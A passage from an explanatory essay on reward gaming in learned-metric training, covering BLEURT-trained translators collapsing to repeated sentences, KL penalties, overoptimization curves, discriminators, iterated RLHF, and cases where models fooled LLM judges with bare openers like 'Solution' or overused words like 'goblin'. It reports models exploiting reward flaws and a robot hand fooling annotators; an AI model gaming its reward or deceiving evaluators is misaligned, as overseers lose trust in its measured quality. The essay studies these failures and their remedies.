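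The other metrics mostly held steady for translation into English, which fits the milder German-English result of Pang et al. Their translator's BLEURT score rose by only 2.5% in relative terms, and they report repetition only on long inputs. A test-set average could easily hide a problem of that size. Yan et al. also report each translator at its BLEURT peak, which came after 5,750 steps for English to German but only 100 for German to English, so the German-English translator had little time to change. The basic method of Yan et al. also had no penalty for moving away from the starting translator, while that of Pang et al. did.

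Yan and colleagues blame both the translation data and the metric. The parallel texts contained many similar hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the translator to produce, and BLEURT then scored them highly. They suggest that BLEURT's training data, which came from related sources, had the same bias. But the frequency of hotel reviews can't be the whole explanation, because the German-English translator learned from the same parallel texts in the other direction and didn't collapse.

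Pang et al. tried two fixes on the English-German translator. The first mixed the BLEURT objective with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. When the BLEURT objective had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, the metrics based on word matching stayed stable and the learned metrics improved. The second combined BLEURT with another metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. This eliminated the repeated outputs. The entropy of the output frequencies, which is low when a translator keeps producing the same sentences, rose from 6.58 to 11.55. That is the highest possible value for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different.

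Yan and colleagues acknowledge that combining metrics works only if the metrics don't share the same flaw. They found COMET more robust than BLEURT, but *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) later described an experiment that used a reference-free version of COMET as the reward, and the reward rose while translation quality declined.

### How bad were the outputs?

The experiments show that ordinary human ratings can contain exploitable flaws, but they don't establish exactly how much quality suffered, because a fall in BLEU doesn't always mean worse translations. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) also trained translation models on BLEURT, and had people compare the results with the original models' output. From German to English, BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94. Yet raters preferred the BLEURT-trained model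 for coverage of the source's meaning in 23% of comparisons and the original in 12%, and were about evenly split on accuracy and fluency. From Japanese to English, BLEU fell by 8 points and the raters were nearly evenly split.

That evidence is also weak. Shu and colleagues used only 50 comparisons for each pair of models, and their crowd workers judged translations against a reference, so they didn't need to know the source language. Freitag and colleagues found that crowd ratings of translations often disagreed with those of professionals. Still, the evidence means that the fall from 23.1 to 21.0 in the MQM experiment doesn't by itself prove that the translations got worse.

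The printed examples are more informative, but only three contain "conduct", and Pang and colleagues don't report how often the word appeared. They report how often ellipses appeared, but not what the rest of those translations were like. An unnecessary ellipsis in an otherwise correct translation might count as a minor punctuation error, and under the MQM weights, 50 of those equal one major error. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking Chinese-English systems reliably takes 3,720 professional ratings per system, but a few dozen would probably have been enough to show whether most translations with ellipses still made sense.

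## The proposed remedies and how they have worked

Pang and colleagues review possible remedies but don't compare them experimentally. Some restrict the generator to keep it away from texts that the reward scores wrongly, and others repair the reward itself. Of these, their own experiments used only the KL penalty, and the models still gamed the reward. Most of the evidence on how well the remedies work comes from other papers.

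### Staying close to the starting generator

A KL penalty is one of several ways to keep a generator close to the model produced by maximum-likelihood training. Researchers can also mix the maximum-likelihood and reinforcement-learning objectives, as Yan and colleagues did with their English-German translator, or alternate between the two kinds of update.

Pang et al. have several reservations about this approach. The starting generator may be poor, especially if reference texts are scarce. *AgreeSum*, for instance, had too few reference summaries because they were expensive to collect, and a summarizer that must stay close to what it learned from them has little room to improve. Rating a text is often easier than writing one, so learned rewards are most attractive for tasks with few references. Even with plenty of references, the penalty can preserve faults of the starting generator, such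 as repetition or very short translations. It also cannot enforce a condition on the outputs as a whole, such as a limit on how many contain an ellipsis.

The weight β is also hard to tune without some measure of quality other than the learned reward.

The Sudoku experiment with the final 7 suggests how much the outcome depends on β. Only 0.1% of the reference outputs ended in 7, so the starting generator probably gave a final 7 a probability of about 0.001. The penalty for always writing it would then be β × log(1,000), or about 6.9β, which is 0.07 at the lowest weight the researchers tried (0.01) and 0.69 at the highest (0.1). If three quarters of the generator's samples were valid to begin with, always ending in 7 would raise its average reward by only about 0.25, which is more than the penalty at the lowest weight but less than the penalty at the highest. If its samples were rarely valid,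 the average reward would rise by nearly 1, which exceeds the penalty at either weight.

### An overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains the most systematic measurement of the KL penalty that was available to Pang and colleagues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted so many measurements that human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on each learned reward and tracked the gold score.

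The gold score rose at first and later fell. They fitted this curve to it:

R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one. α_RL and β_RL are fitted constants, and β_RL is unrelated to the penalty weight β. The gain peaks at d = e^(α_RL/β_RL − 1) and falls back to zero when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller β_RL and nearly the same α_RL, so their gains peaked higher and at a larger d.

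These runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the generator had moved. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as if they had stopped training sooner. The penalty also raised the learned reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between learned and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their set-up also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

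This helps to reconcile Pang et al.'s remark that a larger β may raise true quality with a finding they cite in a footnote, that it doesn't improve the trade-off between gold score and distance. If a run would otherwise go past the peak, a larger β can make it settle nearer the peak and end with better text, but if β is too large, the run settles before reaching the peak. No value of β makes the peak higher, and finding the best value requires a measure of true quality.

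A more recent experiment shows that a strong penalty can also prevent useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model trained with a grader that it could exploit. Without a penalty, the model exploited the grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploitation, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so it had learned little else.

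### Making outputs resemble reference texts

Pang and colleagues also suggest adding a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from reference texts. The generator earns extra reward for outputs that the discriminator classifies as references, and training alternates between the two. If the generator began to put "conduct" into every other sentence, the word would distinguish its outputs from the references, and the discriminator would start to penalize it. The references don't have to be paired with the inputs, which helps when few such pairs are available.

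Pang et al. hypothesize that a discriminator could weed out obviously bad outputs, though they note that it is difficult to train a good text generator with one. The quality of the *AgreeSum* summarizer collapsed without its discriminator, which gives the hypothesis some support.

In a later test, described in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The learned rewards favoured harmony, and the model learned to repeat a few safe chords even with a KL penalty. Adding a discriminator restored variety while preserving harmony. The researchers had to stop the discriminator from learning too fast, so after a warm-up they updated it only when the model was fooling it often enough.

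Twelve experienced musicians also tried the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier one without a discriminator, both for how quickly it adapted and for how much control they felt they had. The earlier system had less training data and lacked another term that encourages variety, so these ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect. However, when Wu and colleagues removed only the discriminator in simulation, variety fell. A discriminator may help less with translation, where a fluent sentence can look just like a reference and still mistranslate the source.

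Pang et al. briefly mention two other options. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar outputs but needs extensive tuning. Training the generator on fixed demonstrations, or on good and bad examples, gives it less opportunity to find errors in the reward.

### New labels for new outputs

The most direct way to repair a reward is to collect human labels for the generator's latest outputs, retrain the reward on them, and repeat. If the generator starts ending every grid in 7, annotators will see many bad grids that end in 7 and mark them invalid. Pang and colleagues call this approach effective, given enough rounds and enough money for good labels. Labels can be expensive for translation, which can require bilingual or professional annotators.

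Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward for each, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α_RL − β_RL log(d/k)) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k).

Running k rounds instead of one therefore adds β_RL d log k. The second round adds 0.69 β_RL d, but the fourth adds only 0.29 β_RL d. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but neither assumption was tested.

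In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator, learned reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. In each round, the gold model labelled outputs for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most methods improved little after the third round, roughly as the formula suggests, and some overoptimization remained in every setup they tried.

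Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also added data, which reduces overoptimization by itself. The results still improved substantially when the researchers kept the amount of data constant, so the new labels helped because they covered the generator's new outputs. The size of the improvement may not carry over to larger datasets. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, rewards learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the first round, with 1,000 labels, may have been unusually weak.

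Starting each round from the original generator was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest generator, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correcting the reward may therefore not be enough to fix a generator that has already learned to game the old one.

The number of labels needed may be falling. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward and a 9-billion-parameter language model together after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, their method sampled 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which the reward was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 labels of the original model's outputs. Earlier methods of this type eventually collapsed even with new labels, which the researchers prevented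 by adding a small positive value to each training signal. A reward model both simulated the human choices and scored the results, so the tenfold reduction has yet to be shown with people.

Simulated annotators also can't show whether a generator learns to fool human annotators. OpenAI researchers had seen a robotic hand learn to do this by appearing to grasp a ball. Pang et al. were unsure what the equivalent would be in text generation.

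More rounds of labeling by the same unrepresentative annotators would preserve their bias. Pang et al. cite a finding that training on human feedback can amplify one-sided political views, which the cited paper attributes to the selection of annotators. As an alternative, Pang et al. suggest written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a language model judges outputs against a list of rules. People can then inspect and debate the rules, but the judging model may also have exploitable flaws.

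### Reusing the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to correct for covariate shift without any new labels. Their reward data consist of pairs of texts, a and b, written by the starting generator for the same input, with a label for the better one. They retrain the reward partway through reinforcement learning and give each pair the weight

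w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) × π_start(b)],

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting generators give to each text. If the current generator is three times as likely to write either text, the pair counts nine times as much. The new reward should therefore be more accurate on the kinds of text the generator now produces.

An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, the win rate rose from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The method also beat the same researchers' baselines, which used PPO or a similar method, for three other summarizers and two chatbots, though the margin for the chatbots was only about three percentage points.

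It is less clear that the weights deserve the credit. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty, so that after each retraining it measured distance from the latest generator instead of the original one. They tested the parts separately, with one run of each:

| Training method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO, resetting auxiliary training state | 60.0 |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5 |
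| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The weights were also very mild. Extreme weights make training erratic, so the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns even a weight of a billion into 1.02. Powers up to 0.03 gave no consistent improvement.

The change to the KL penalty may have worked for another reason. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the generator barely affect its reward, and that learned rewards were more accurate there. Penalizing steepness directly worked better than a KL penalty in its experiments. The paper doesn't show that this keeps a generator out of flat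 regions where the learned reward is wrong. The Sudoku grids ending in 7 may be such a region, since nearly all of them earned high reward. Moving the reference also isn't always enough. In *ARMOR* (2026), a language model improved briefly and then became unstable, although its penalty was measured from the best model so far and β was 0.1.

Reweighting would also have a different effect on each of Pang and colleagues' three causes of reward gaming. It could help with the natural correlation in the second Sudoku variant by giving more weight to the 200 or so invalid grids with a clean bottom row. It could not help in the third variant, because the reward data contain no grids ending in 2 to 9. It could do harm in the first variant, because the 500 mislabelled grids would count for more as the generator wrote more grids ending in 7.

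### Repairs in large language models

Two later cases bear on Pang and colleagues' suspicion that suppressing one overused token would only bring out others, although neither tests it directly.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters to judge whether answers matched a reference solution. The model they were training on these judgments ended up producing only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no reasoning after them. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the judge accepted "Solution" as a correct answer 90.5% of the time.

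To make a more robust judge, they took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled examples, had another model write new answers, and kept only the first sentence of each, labelled as wrong. They added these to the 160,000 and trained two smaller judges on the result. Across five benchmarks and ten test strings, these are the average and worst rates of false acceptance:

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst (%) |
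|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, no extra training | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| 7 billion, no extra training | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| 7 billion, original 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| 7 billion, with the 20,000 added | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 32 billion, with the 20,000 added | 0.8 | 5.4 |

The original examples produced most of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter judge, and the additions removed most of the remaining problem. The additions had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one benchmark and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one.

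The test strings, which included punctuation marks and words in other languages, did not appear among the added examples, so the judges had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. Such a list would probably have failed, as Pang et al. would expect. When Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar to "Thought process:", they found that "mental process" also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o 16.1% of the time on the arithmetic problems. But rejecting ten fixed strings is easier than withstanding a generator that trains against the judge and can search for new ones.

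The other case, like "conduct", involves a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" in them.

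The habit also spread beyond that personality. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which models' outputs became examples for later supervised training, which made the words even more common.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its supervised training data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The model kept the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit for Codex, its coding tool.

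OpenAI also found that the words "raccoons", "trolls", "ogres" and "pigeons" were overused. It doesn't say that they replaced "goblins" after it suppressed that word, though the pattern resembles the game of whack-a-mole that Pang et al. describe. The instruction in Codex comes closest to suppressing a token, but OpenAI doesn't report what the model wrote instead.

Both cases differ from the setting Pang and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues' original judge was a general language model not trained on human ratings for the task, and OpenAI doesn't describe its Nerdy reward as learned from human ratings. Mentioning a goblin in an otherwise good answer is also a much smaller fault than producing an invalid Sudoku or a garbled translation.
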